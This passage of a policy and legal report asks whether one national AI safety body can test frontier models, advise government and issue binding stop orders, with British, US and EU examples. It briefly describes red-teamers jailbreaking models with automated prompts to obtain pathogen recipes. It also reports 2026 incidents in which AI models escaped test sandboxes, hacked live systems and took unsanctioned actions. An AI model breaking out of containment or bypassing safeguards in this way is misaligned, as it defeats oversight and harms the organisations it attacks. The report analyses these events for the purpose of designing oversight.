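# Can one national AI safety body advise government, test AI models and issue binding orders?

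## The three functions and the bodies that perform them today

An AI safety body is a public body that works mainly on the risks of advanced AI. Britain set up the first in November 2023, and about a dozen jurisdictions now have one. Almost all of them test frontier models (the most capable models of their time) and tell governments what they find. Hardly any can issue binding orders to companies. In 2026 legislators in London and Washington began to debate whether to add that power and whether the bodies that test models should hold it.

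### Testing, advising and ordering

Suppose a company is a month away from releasing a new model. A public body gets early access. Its staff use prompts to bypass the model's safeguards and find that it will then guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. They write to the responsible minister. The body then orders the company to hold the release until the safeguards work.

The first function is evaluation, meaning technical testing of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes a session in which four British government experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. It refused, so they sent it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe. Their institute passes findings like that to the developer to fix. Such a test changes nobody's legal position. The developer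 agreed to give the testers access and no licence depends on the result, so a court has nothing to quash. A developer that dislikes the finding can decline to hand over its next model. If the body could compel access, its demand for the model would itself be an order.

Advice, such as a letter to a minister, is information or recommendations to government that bind nobody. On 29 November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026) reports that its staff believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outrun the ability to oversee and control them. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* recounts that Burnham read passages to a committee of senior MPs the next day. He was free to ignore the letter, and it did not require any company to change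 anything.

Courts mostly decline to review official advice. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the US Supreme Court refused to review a report from the Commerce Secretary to the President because the President was free not to follow it. The EU treaties likewise exclude "recommendations and opinions" from the Court of Justice's review. British judges are somewhat more willing to review official advice that misstates the law, but a mistake about an AI model is a different kind of error. Advice starts to resemble a decision when a minister cannot safely refuse it. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the US Supreme Court let ranchers challenge a wildlife agency's formally advisory opinion because the agency that received it risked penalties for ignoring it.

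The last step is a binding order, which a company must obey or face a legal penalty. A stop order is a binding order that suspends or restricts the development, release or use of a model. The order needs a basis in law; without one, the company does not have to obey. The company can challenge the order through judicial review, in which a court checks whether a public body acted lawfully. In Britain and the United States, other people whom the order harms, such as customers, can often sue too, but in the EU it is much harder for outsiders to do so. Once the order is challenged in court, the earlier testing becomes evidence, and the company's lawyers will want to see what the staff told the minister.

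### Two questions that people run together

A country can allow one body to hold all three functions but forbid the same people from performing all three in one case.

In the pathogen example, an engineer finds the flaw, drafts the letter to the minister, argues inside the body for a stop order, and then sits on the panel that decides whether to issue it. A company could reasonably object that the engineer made up their mind weeks ago. The body could meet that objection by giving the decision to staff who had no part in the testing and hearing the engineer as a witness, without the need for a second body. Lawyers call such rules "separation of functions". They call it "combination of functions" when one body investigates, brings and decides the same case.

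It can also be hard to say where a body begins and ends. In mid-2026 the US Commerce Department blocked two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, using export controls, which Congress has largely exempted from ordinary judicial review. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's model-testing office, is part of the same department and appears to have tested the technology days before the models went offline. This could be described as one department testing and then giving the order, or as one office testing while other people decided. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the evaluations seem to have had little influence on the people who decided.

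### The British and American institutes

A safety institute is an AI safety body that tests and advises but cannot give orders. Britain's, here UK AISI, was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, when it became the AI Security Institute (Jackson, 2025, *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*). It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until 22 July 2026, when Burnham broke up that department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Machinery of Government changes*). The institute is now in the department that serves the prime minister, the most important reader of its work. Before the move, Jade Leung already worked in both testing and advice, as the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser.

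Just before the move, the AI Security Institute had £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff, by its own figures. The government added £120 million in its October budget, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The weak point is access to models, which UK AISI gets before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Reports emerged in September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. The institute wrote that Anthropic had not given its Mythos 5.1 model to any organisation outside the United States. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* states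 that the Trump administration had blocked access. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* is more cautious, noting that ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access. In either case, the institute had no legal power to demand the models.

CAISI is the successor to the US AI Safety Institute and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency better known for measurement than enforcement. In autumn 2026 the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI; bills drafted before then use the older name. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

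AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one, while Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times the American one. The figures differ because Transformer counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, and AP apparently does not. Transformer also gives UK AISI more than three times the staff, which would leave CAISI with dozens of people.

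CAISI also tests by agreement with developers, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that it has a part in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment. It has no permanent director, some of its officials now answer informally to the White House, and it has stopped publishing its assessments. No statute sets out its job. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on its findings, and UK AISI's findings create no such duty either. The two institutes still differ a good deal in what they get done, so money and standing inside government evidently matter too. By Transformer's count, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI.

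### Twenty jurisdictions compared

By contrast, the European Union's AI Office can both evaluate a model and act against its developer, including by fining it. The Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act.

In August 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) made it clearer how unusual that is by comparing nineteen countries and the EU. None of the twenty hosts a frontier developer, which excludes the United States and China. Between 8 June and 30 July, five researchers searched gazettes, statute databases, and ministry and regulator websites. They accepted no press reports or summaries as sources, and sent their findings for each jurisdiction to outside experts. They found 101 legal and policy instruments naming 144 public bodies, and recorded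 whether each body had enforcement powers.

Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI. Ten are countries with a national institute: Britain, Canada, Germany, India, Australia, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Switzerland and France. None of those institutes has enforcement powers. The eleventh is the EU, whose AI Office is the only one of the eleven bodies that can act on its own evaluation results.

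The count is a little different for AI-specific bodies of every kind, testers or not. The researchers found 31, of which four hold enforcement powers:

- the EU's AI Office
- the United Arab Emirates' Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council
- the Emirates' Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, set up in June 2026
- the Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner in Kenya, which parliament has yet to create: the bill for it is still in committee

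Nearly half of the 144 bodies have enforcement power, but most of these are older regulators and ministries, such as financial supervisors, that later took on AI. (In this report, a regulator is a public body that can issue binding orders or penalties to companies.) Legal duties to test AI models are much rarer. Of 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, six are in binding law. Only two of those, one in the EU AI Act and one in South Korea's framework law, require the company that built a model to evaluate it.

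These counts cover only powers on paper. Schwab and colleagues did not measure whether a body has the staff to use its powers, and they left out defence and national security, where some of UK AISI's work lies. They also read the Arabic texts with AI-assisted translation, which is a reason for some caution about the two Emirati entries. A body can have influence without formal powers, too, and a Japanese expert told them that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Still, the main result is hard to dismiss, because it rests on powers missing from ten institutes' founding texts, and the British text is explicit on this point.

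### Why the first institutes had no powers

Ministers wrote in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the Institute "is not a regulator". The Institute would not take responsibility for release decisions or certify any system as safe.

They gave three reasons. First, governments had to understand the technology better before they could write sensible rules, so testing had to come before regulation. Second, evaluations might miss what a model can do or overrate its safeguards, which makes them a weak basis for a verdict. Third, developers had no clear channel for telling government what they knew, and competition law and trade secrets limited what they could tell each other. The institute was to be a "trusted intermediary" through which information would flow voluntarily. The third reason has held up best, because UK AISI still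 depends on companies choosing to give it access. The first two were reasons to wait, and they weaken as the testers get better at their work.

Speed probably mattered too. A government can set up a research unit inside a department without an Act of Parliament, but it usually needs one to create a body that can give companies orders. After Labour took office in 2024, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told executives that a coming AI bill would turn the institute into an "arm's length government body", as Jackson reported, but no such bill had appeared by September 2026. Schwab and colleagues saw the same sequence in several other places, including Japan, Canada and Singapore, where governments built the capacity to test and put off imposing obligations.

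### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a controlled environment built to test their hacking ability and had broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that some of its models had reached the internet and compromised three organisations, apparently because the company and its evaluation partner had misunderstood each other about the set-up, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). UK AISI also reported that month on nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action across ten evaluation runs. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government health statistics website during training. On 27 November attackers hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Judging by the attack's speed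 and nature, Burnham said it was "enabled using AI tools".

Politicians cite these events together, but they call for different powers. The escapes happened while companies were still training or testing their models, so an order to delay release would have come too late. Only an order covering development, or rules on how to run dangerous tests, could have prevented them. If Burnham is right, whoever attacked the pensions department misused tools that were already obtainable. UK AISI's nineteen cases raise another problem, because a body with power to punish developers for botched tests may have botched some itself, and someone else would have to investigate those.

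Politicians still reacted quickly. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman sponsoring a bill to establish CAISI in law, told a House hearing that the Hugging Face attack showed how urgent its mission was. In a letter published by the UK Parliament, a committee asked ministers whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient. In August Narayan said, in remarks quoted in ITPro's *Reports*, that the government would consider regulation to force testing before deployment if that proved the right mechanism, and Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill. Other bills in both countries would go as far as banning superintelligent systems.

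The British government has so far funded work on AI safety but avoided issuing binding orders. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), its October budget put £40 million into a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate rogue agents, alongside the extra funds for UK AISI, so investigation may fall to yet another body. When Narayan announced new protections that month, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in them, as quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

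## Where the power to give binding orders comes from

Ministers set up UK AISI without asking Parliament. In English law the Crown can hire staff, rent computers, sign contracts and publish reports, much as a private person can, and everything UK AISI does is covered by those freedoms. Any consultancy could test a model by agreement with its developer, and anyone can offer the government advice.

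A private person cannot order a company to withdraw a product, and neither can a minister without an Act of Parliament. Judges held in the *Case of Proclamations* (1610) that the king could not create a new offence by proclamation. In *Entick v Carrington* (1765), a secretary of state had signed a warrant to search a writer's house for seditious papers. The court found that no law let him issue it, and the men who carried out the search had to pay the writer damages. A letter from UK AISI ordering a developer to stop a release would likewise have almost no legal force.

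The same is true in American law. During the Korean War, President Truman seized the steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that he could not do so because neither a statute nor the Constitution allowed it. Congress gave CAISI's parent agency a general mandate to do research and cooperate with industry, which allows CAISI to sign testing agreements but not to issue binding orders.

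In discussions of UK AISI, "statutory footing" can mean a law that establishes the body or a law that creates the power to give binding orders. Britain's Climate Change Committee was established by statute but can only advise and report. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets a minister block the purchase of a company, but the civil servants who prepare those decisions have worked in a unit that no statute established. Under *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), officials can exercise a minister's powers in the minister's name. So Parliament could give a Cabinet Office minister the power to issue stop orders, and UK AISI's staff could in principle use it the next day, without the institute having any legal existence of its own.

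### Britain's promised statute

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new Labour government said it would seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful models. Peter Kyle later promised executives an arm's-length body, which was never created. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether ministers planned to give the institute binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra's answer, in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), did not say yes or no, but said that the institute was committed to scientific research and that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in March 2026 Lloyd committed the government to making sure the institute "has the ability to deliver on its responsibilities". The government could meet that commitment with either a bigger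 budget or an Act.

Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a debate on 16 June 2026, four days after the American order against Anthropic. One peer said that UK AISI had found ways round the guardrails of Fable 5 and Mythos before launch, including some that could extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models regardless. The peer asked whether ministers would give the institute power to delay or prevent a launch. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models, and said that sector regulators were best placed to handle the risks. This did not answer the question, because a financial regulator can tell banks how to use a model but has no say in whether it is released. The peer's case was also incomplete, because nobody told the House whether Anthropic had fixed the weaknesses before the launch.

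In July the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, where MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) also reported a new AI Taskforce. The move took only an announcement because the institute had no statutory functions to transfer. Ministers could also close the institute by announcement.

In September, after the summer's incidents, Narayan (2026) told MPs in *Artificial intelligence update* that ministers would consider stronger protections through cyber-security codes and guidance, with the institute supplying evidence and expertise. By October he was promising to "legislate wherever necessary", ITPro reported. The measure closest to law was a possible duty to report AI incidents, added to a cyber-security bill already in the Lords. Even that duty might have applied to operators of essential services that suffer an attack, not to AI companies.

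On 18 November, MPs on the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when public and company assessments differ. The ten gaps they list in British safeguards include the lack of a statutory power to access models and the lack of a power to stop one. They asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, distinct from UK AISI, that could pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit deployment and suspend services, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Under their proposal, ministers would decide how much risk the country accepts.

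Burnham's four guardrails, which he set out for senior MPs on 30 November, are vaguer. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* lists them as human control with the ability to step in, transparency from developers, oversight by independent experts, and keeping the technology from bad actors. The first may mean that the state should be able to step in against a developer's wishes, a power UK AISI lacks. The institute's legal position has not changed since 2023.

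Parliament could fill the gap with an Act in almost any terms. No British constitutional rule caps how much power an Act can give a minister or regulator, although judges read vague powers narrowly when basic rights are at stake. EU law is stricter about what its agencies may decide. Geography is a harder limit for Britain because, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted, most of the strongest models come from American and Chinese firms outside its jurisdiction. A British order could realistically keep a model off the British market, but stopping a training run in Texas would require the American government's help.

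### What Congress can hand over

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so Congress cannot let an agency make any law it likes. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has asked whether a statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. This test is easy to pass, and the Court has struck down delegations to government bodies for failing it in only two cases, both in 1935.

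The latest challenge to Congress giving power to an agency failed in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect from phone companies whatever was "sufficient" to support affordable service for groups such as poor and rural customers. The challengers called this a tax without a ceiling. The Supreme Court upheld it by six votes to three. Justice Kagan wrote that Congress must make clear what policy the agency must pursue and where its authority ends, and must give more guidance when it gives more power, but need not specify an amount. The Court also let the commission use a private company to calculate the amounts, because the commission still made the decision.

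The major questions doctrine is more dangerous to an AI regulator. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let the environmental agency use an obscure clause of an old statute to push the country's power stations away from coal. The majority required clear authorisation from Congress for a decision of that economic and political weight. Deciding which frontier models Americans can use is surely of similar weight. An agency that claimed this power under a general clause about product safety or standards would probably lose in court, but a statute that explicitly authorised stop orders for AI models would satisfy the doctrine.

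In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the forty-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. If a law covers any "frontier model" and a developer releases a smaller model trained on a frontier model's answers, a judge now decides whether the law covers the smaller one, with the agency's view as one argument among others. Congress can still expressly leave a choice to the agency, for instance by telling it to define a term. *Loper Bright* also did not change how courts review an agency's findings of fact. Testers would still assess whether a model can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, and in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983) the Court told judges to be most deferential when an agency is making predictions at the frontiers of science.

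### How precisely the law must define the danger

The Constitution allows Congress to give an agency power in broad terms. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), the Court upheld an instruction to set air-quality limits "requisite to protect the public health", and Justice Scalia wrote that a statute need not fix how much of a harm is too much. A law against models that pose "an unreasonable risk to public safety" would probably be specific enough too. Vague wording would still cause trouble later, because judges can interpret it against the agency, and a company facing penalties has a due process right to fair notice of what the law forbids.

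A legal definition can be precise without numbers. Under American mining law, a federal inspector can order people out of a mine that is in "imminent danger", which the statute defines as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before anyone can fix it. The definition specifies the type of harm, its likelihood and the time available. An AI version might cover a model that could reasonably be expected to help an unskilled person cause mass casualties before its developer can repair the safeguards.

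That version is harder to apply than the original. An inspector can see a cracked roof, but the harm from a dangerous model depends on someone choosing to misuse it, and testers disagree about how much the model adds to what a search engine offers. Congress could reduce disputes by specifying which models the law covers, whose tests count as evidence, and how long an order lasts. A threshold in computing power is easy to check but goes out of date, so it would be sensible to put a number in the statute and let the agency revise it. The danger itself is better defined in words than by a number.

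### The June 2026 order, step by step

On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, with the director of the National Security Agency deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers to share those models with the government, for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

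Trump gave up little with the disclaimer. Just Security pointed out that he could not have created a licensing scheme without an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one. The disclaimer also applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already hold by law. Ten days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used one of those powers.

The dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about one in Fable 5. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw its models, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Accounts of the jailbreak's severity differed from the start. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly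 the White House's AI czar, said it could yield a working cyber weapon, while Anthropic said it had surfaced a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

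Until then, refusing had been possible. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* explained that when the White House intervened over Mythos earlier in the year, it only made a request, which Anthropic could in theory have ignored, though this would have worsened their relationship. Ignoring a licence requirement, however, carries penalties.

The White House at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could circumvent Anthropic's guardrails, a standard that security experts thought might be impossible to meet. After two weeks of talks, Lutnick let roughly 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak. Lau and colleagues reported that Lutnick reserved the right in his letter to reconsider if the company failed to keep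 its commitments.

### Whether the order was lawful

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions that Lutnick relied on. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation under the Act lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick gave that risk as his reason.

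Commerce has fairly often used these private notices, known as "is-informed" letters, to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented. The military-intelligence rule concerns a short list of countries, but Lutnick applied it to all foreigners, including Canadians.

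His more basic difficulty was the word "export". When a user in Toronto types a question into Fable, the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on Anthropic's servers, and only the answer is sent to the user. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department itself said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the power already existed. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that, under a 2016 rule, a technology does not count as released to a foreigner merely because they could access it.

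Commerce could answer that access may leak the technology itself, because a foreign rival can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own on the replies (distillation). Yet under the export rules, showing compiled software to foreigners in the United States is not a controlled release, even though an engineer could reverse-engineer it with effort. Rozenshtein offers a better argument: the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers could include instructions for a cyber weapon. But Lutnick's letter targeted the models, not particular answers, and he identified no controlled item that the answers would help anyone build. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" three days after the order, before the text was public. Now that the text is out, the theory looks weaker, at least for ordinary customers,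 but it is quite strong for foreign staff who handle the weights.

In a letter, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act sets for emerging technologies, which tests supported its finding, and whether unrestricted models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter did not need one. He said the decision rested on the department's own evaluation of the risk, and CAISI is the office that does such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with Transformer's account that CAISI's evaluations had little influence. No statute links a CAISI finding to an export order, so neither account would make the order unlawful.

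Legion LegalTech, a software company and Anthropic customer with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order went beyond the 2018 Act (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). The argument was good but hard to bring to court, because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute under which people challenge federal agencies. Apart from constitutional claims, that leaves only the argument that an official acted entirely outside his powers, and the Supreme Court had described that kind of claim as unlikely to succeed in *NRC v. Texas* (2025). The exemption also makes *Loper Bright* a weaker precedent here, because the justices based that ruling on the Administrative Procedure Act.

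Legion could cite *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026) in its favor. The Supreme Court held that an emergency-powers statute did not let the president impose tariffs, and three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. The government therefore still needs clear words in a statute when it labels an action foreign affairs. But Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which left little for a judge to quash. A court may never rule on the theory, so a later Commerce Secretary could still use it.

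### Whether borrowed powers are enough

The first argument for relying on existing law is speed. Commerce took a model off the market in an evening, while Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by October (Slaughter and May, *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight*, 2026). Some also think a new power created for AI would be worse than none. The James Madison Institute argued that developers can already share models with CAISI before release without new legal authority, and that a regulatory chokepoint will become a political weapon for whichever administration inherits it.

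June's events show that an old statute can stop a model, but it worked partly by luck. The order was about foreigners, so if Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, it could have kept Fable running for every American, including any criminal who knew the jailbreak. Export law is also weakest where a release is hardest to undo, because the regulations exempt software that its maker has published widely, and that exemption may cover a model whose weights anyone can download. Export law also does not give officials a right to test a model beforehand or to make a company run its own experiments safely. It is not clear that an export ban would have prevented July's escapes.

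A stronger objection concerns what happened next. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, and on 8 July the administration approved a general launch. OpenAI had received no order. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that none was needed, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler came close to confirming this when he told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary route. Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force, has since said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not cooperate, according to Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*.

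The agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, but the administration did not publish it. By October, outsiders therefore could not establish which models it covers, who may read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The last question mattered to UK AISI, which had heard in September that the White House wanted new models kept from it. Dean Ball, who wrote much of the administration's 2025 AI plan and has since joined OpenAI, said the approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret".

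The James Madison Institute's chokepoint therefore already exists, and no statute limits it, so leaving the law alone does not keep politics out. The Center for American Progress on the left, the libertarian Cato and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation all object to this arrangement, which the foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls a de facto involuntary licensing regime. They fear favouritism, and Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon makes that fear reasonable, although nobody has shown that the quarrel caused the June order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* pointed out that, with no agreed threshold for danger, outsiders could not tell a safety decision from an attempt to crush a disliked company.

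A statute written for this purpose could require a published standard, written reasons and a route to court, and could make orders expire unless renewed. Courts may require some of these safeguards anyway. If judges treat a model's output as speech under the First Amendment, a licensing scheme would need clear criteria and prompt review to survive. Even Amodei, whose company lost the most from the June order, had written days earlier that the government should be able to block a model that outside testing finds unacceptably dangerous, as long as the law protects developers from arbitrary decisions.

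The statute's safeguards would also have to cover restrictions imposed under other laws, or officials could avoid them by using those laws instead. If Congress creates a careful procedure for stop orders but leaves the Export Control Reform Act as it is, an official in a hurry could still send a letter under that act without holding a hearing or publishing reasons. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override to apply to any restriction on a model, whatever law the government invokes.

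## United States law on one agency investigating and deciding

A statute authorizing stop orders would also have to specify who decides whether to issue them. In June the Commerce Department both assessed the risk from Anthropic's models and signed the order against them, under a law that Congress had exempted from the general rules on agency decisions. Those rules would have allowed much the same thing, because American law lets an agency investigate a company and then rule on its case. The limits apply mainly to individual staff and, since 2024, to fines.

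The complaint that it is unfair for one agency to investigate and decide rests on the old maxim that nobody may judge their own case. American courts apply it strictly to people with something to gain. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the Supreme Court reversed a conviction by a village mayor who tried people for possessing alcohol and earned a fee only when he convicted them. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), self-employed optometrists on an Alabama board were trying to revoke the licences of optometrists who worked for a chain, and stood to gain their customers. An AI agency would probably break the same rule if it put employees of rival developers on the panel that decides about a model.

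An agency that investigates a company and then rules against it gains nothing in that sense. The worry is that the people who built the case can no longer judge it with an open mind. Courts take that worry seriously in particular cases but have refused to adopt a general rule against one agency doing both jobs.

### The constitutional minimum

In 1937 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against cement makers over a system that fixed the delivered price a buyer paid. It had already investigated the industry and reported to Congress and the President, and some commissioners had made clear that they thought the system illegal. The cement makers asked the commissioners to stand aside. In *FTC v. Cement Institute* (1948), the Supreme Court held that they did not have to. It reasoned that the companies had been free to produce evidence and cross-examine witnesses, and that an earlier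 opinion did not mean the commissioners' minds were closed. Also, no other agency could have heard the case. An AI safety body would be in a similar position if it warned the President about a type of model and then heard a case against a company that made one.

The leading case concerns Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions in Milwaukee under a licence from a Wisconsin board of practising physicians. In 1973 the board held a closed investigative hearing, which his lawyer could attend but not cross-examine witnesses. It then announced a second hearing to decide whether he had practised under a false name, split fees or let an unlicensed doctor perform abortions, and whether to suspend his licence. A lower court stopped the second hearing because the board would be ruling on charges from its own investigation.

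In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a unanimous Supreme Court reversed the lower court. Justice White wrote that a challenger must overcome a presumption that officials are honest. The challenger must also show, on "a realistic appraisal of psychological tendencies and human weakness", that letting the same people investigate and decide creates too great a risk of bias. The fact that officials saw the evidence during an investigation is not enough to show this. White pointed out that a judge can sign an arrest warrant and later preside over the trial.

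The ruling still allows challenges on particular facts. White thought there would be a serious problem if officials' first view of the evidence prevented fair consideration at the hearing. An AI agency would come close to this problem if its director treated the testers' finding as settled and let the developer argue only about how to comply. White also distinguished cases in which an official reviews his own earlier decision, so a different official should hear an internal appeal against a stop order. The Wisconsin board changed its practice anyway, assigning each new case to one member for investigation and keeping the other members out of that investigation.

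*Pangburn v. CAB* (1962), which White cited, is closer to AI testing. The Civil Aeronautics Board published a report blaming a crash on pilot error and then heard the pilot's appeal against the suspension of his licence. The appeals court allowed the board to do both, partly because Congress had told it to report on the cause of every civil air accident. An AI safety body with a legal duty to publish its evaluations could make the same argument.

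### Section 554(d), clause by clause

Congress can set stricter requirements than the Constitution does, and it did so for some decisions in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. In the 1930s, a presidential committee had criticized commissions that acted as both prosecutor and judge. The 1945 Senate report on the bill, which the Justice Department (2014) has put online, quotes the committee's charge that these commissions' rulings "lie under the suspicion of being rationalizations" of what they had earlier found as prosecutors. The committee wanted to separate both the functions and the staff completely, but Congress separated the staff and mostly exempted the agency heads.

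The rules are in section 554 of title 5 of the U.S. Code. They apply when another statute requires an agency to decide a case "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing". This process, called formal adjudication, works much like a trial without a jury, and the agency must base its decision on the evidence presented at the hearing.

Section 554(a) exempts some cases from these rules even when a statute requires such a hearing. One exception covers decisions that rest solely on inspections or tests. It suits grain grading, where the test result largely settles the matter, but a developer would argue that finding a model's safeguards inadequate always requires judgement. Another covers military and foreign affairs functions, which an administration might invoke for a model that it regards as a weapon. A third, which is relevant to fines, covers any matter that a court will later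 try from scratch.

Under section 554(d), the employee who presides over the hearing, usually an administrative law judge, may not consult anyone about a disputed fact unless all parties can take part, and may not work under anyone who investigates or prosecutes for the agency. Staff who investigated or prosecuted a case may not help decide or advise on that case or any "factually related" case, but they may appear as witnesses or counsel in public proceedings.

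The words "factually related" could apply broadly in AI. If an engineer finds a jailbreak in one company's model that also works on a rival's, the engineer should probably stay out of the decisions about both companies. It is less clear whether routine testing counts as investigating "in a case". An engineer who runs the standard tests on every new model could say that no case existed at the time, because no one had yet thought of an order. The developer would reply that the case rests on the engineer's results. Given this uncertainty, a careful agency would treat the engineer as an investigator.

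The bar does not apply to the agency itself or to members of the body that heads it. A director can therefore approve an investigation, read the results, authorise the charges and decide the case. This exception probably does not cover a director who earlier worked on the investigation as a member of staff. In *Amos Treat v. SEC* (1962), an appeals court found a violation of due process because a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had previously worked on the investigation as an SEC employee. An agency that promoted its chief tester to director would face this objection in every case about a model that person had tested.

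### When approval of a model is a licence

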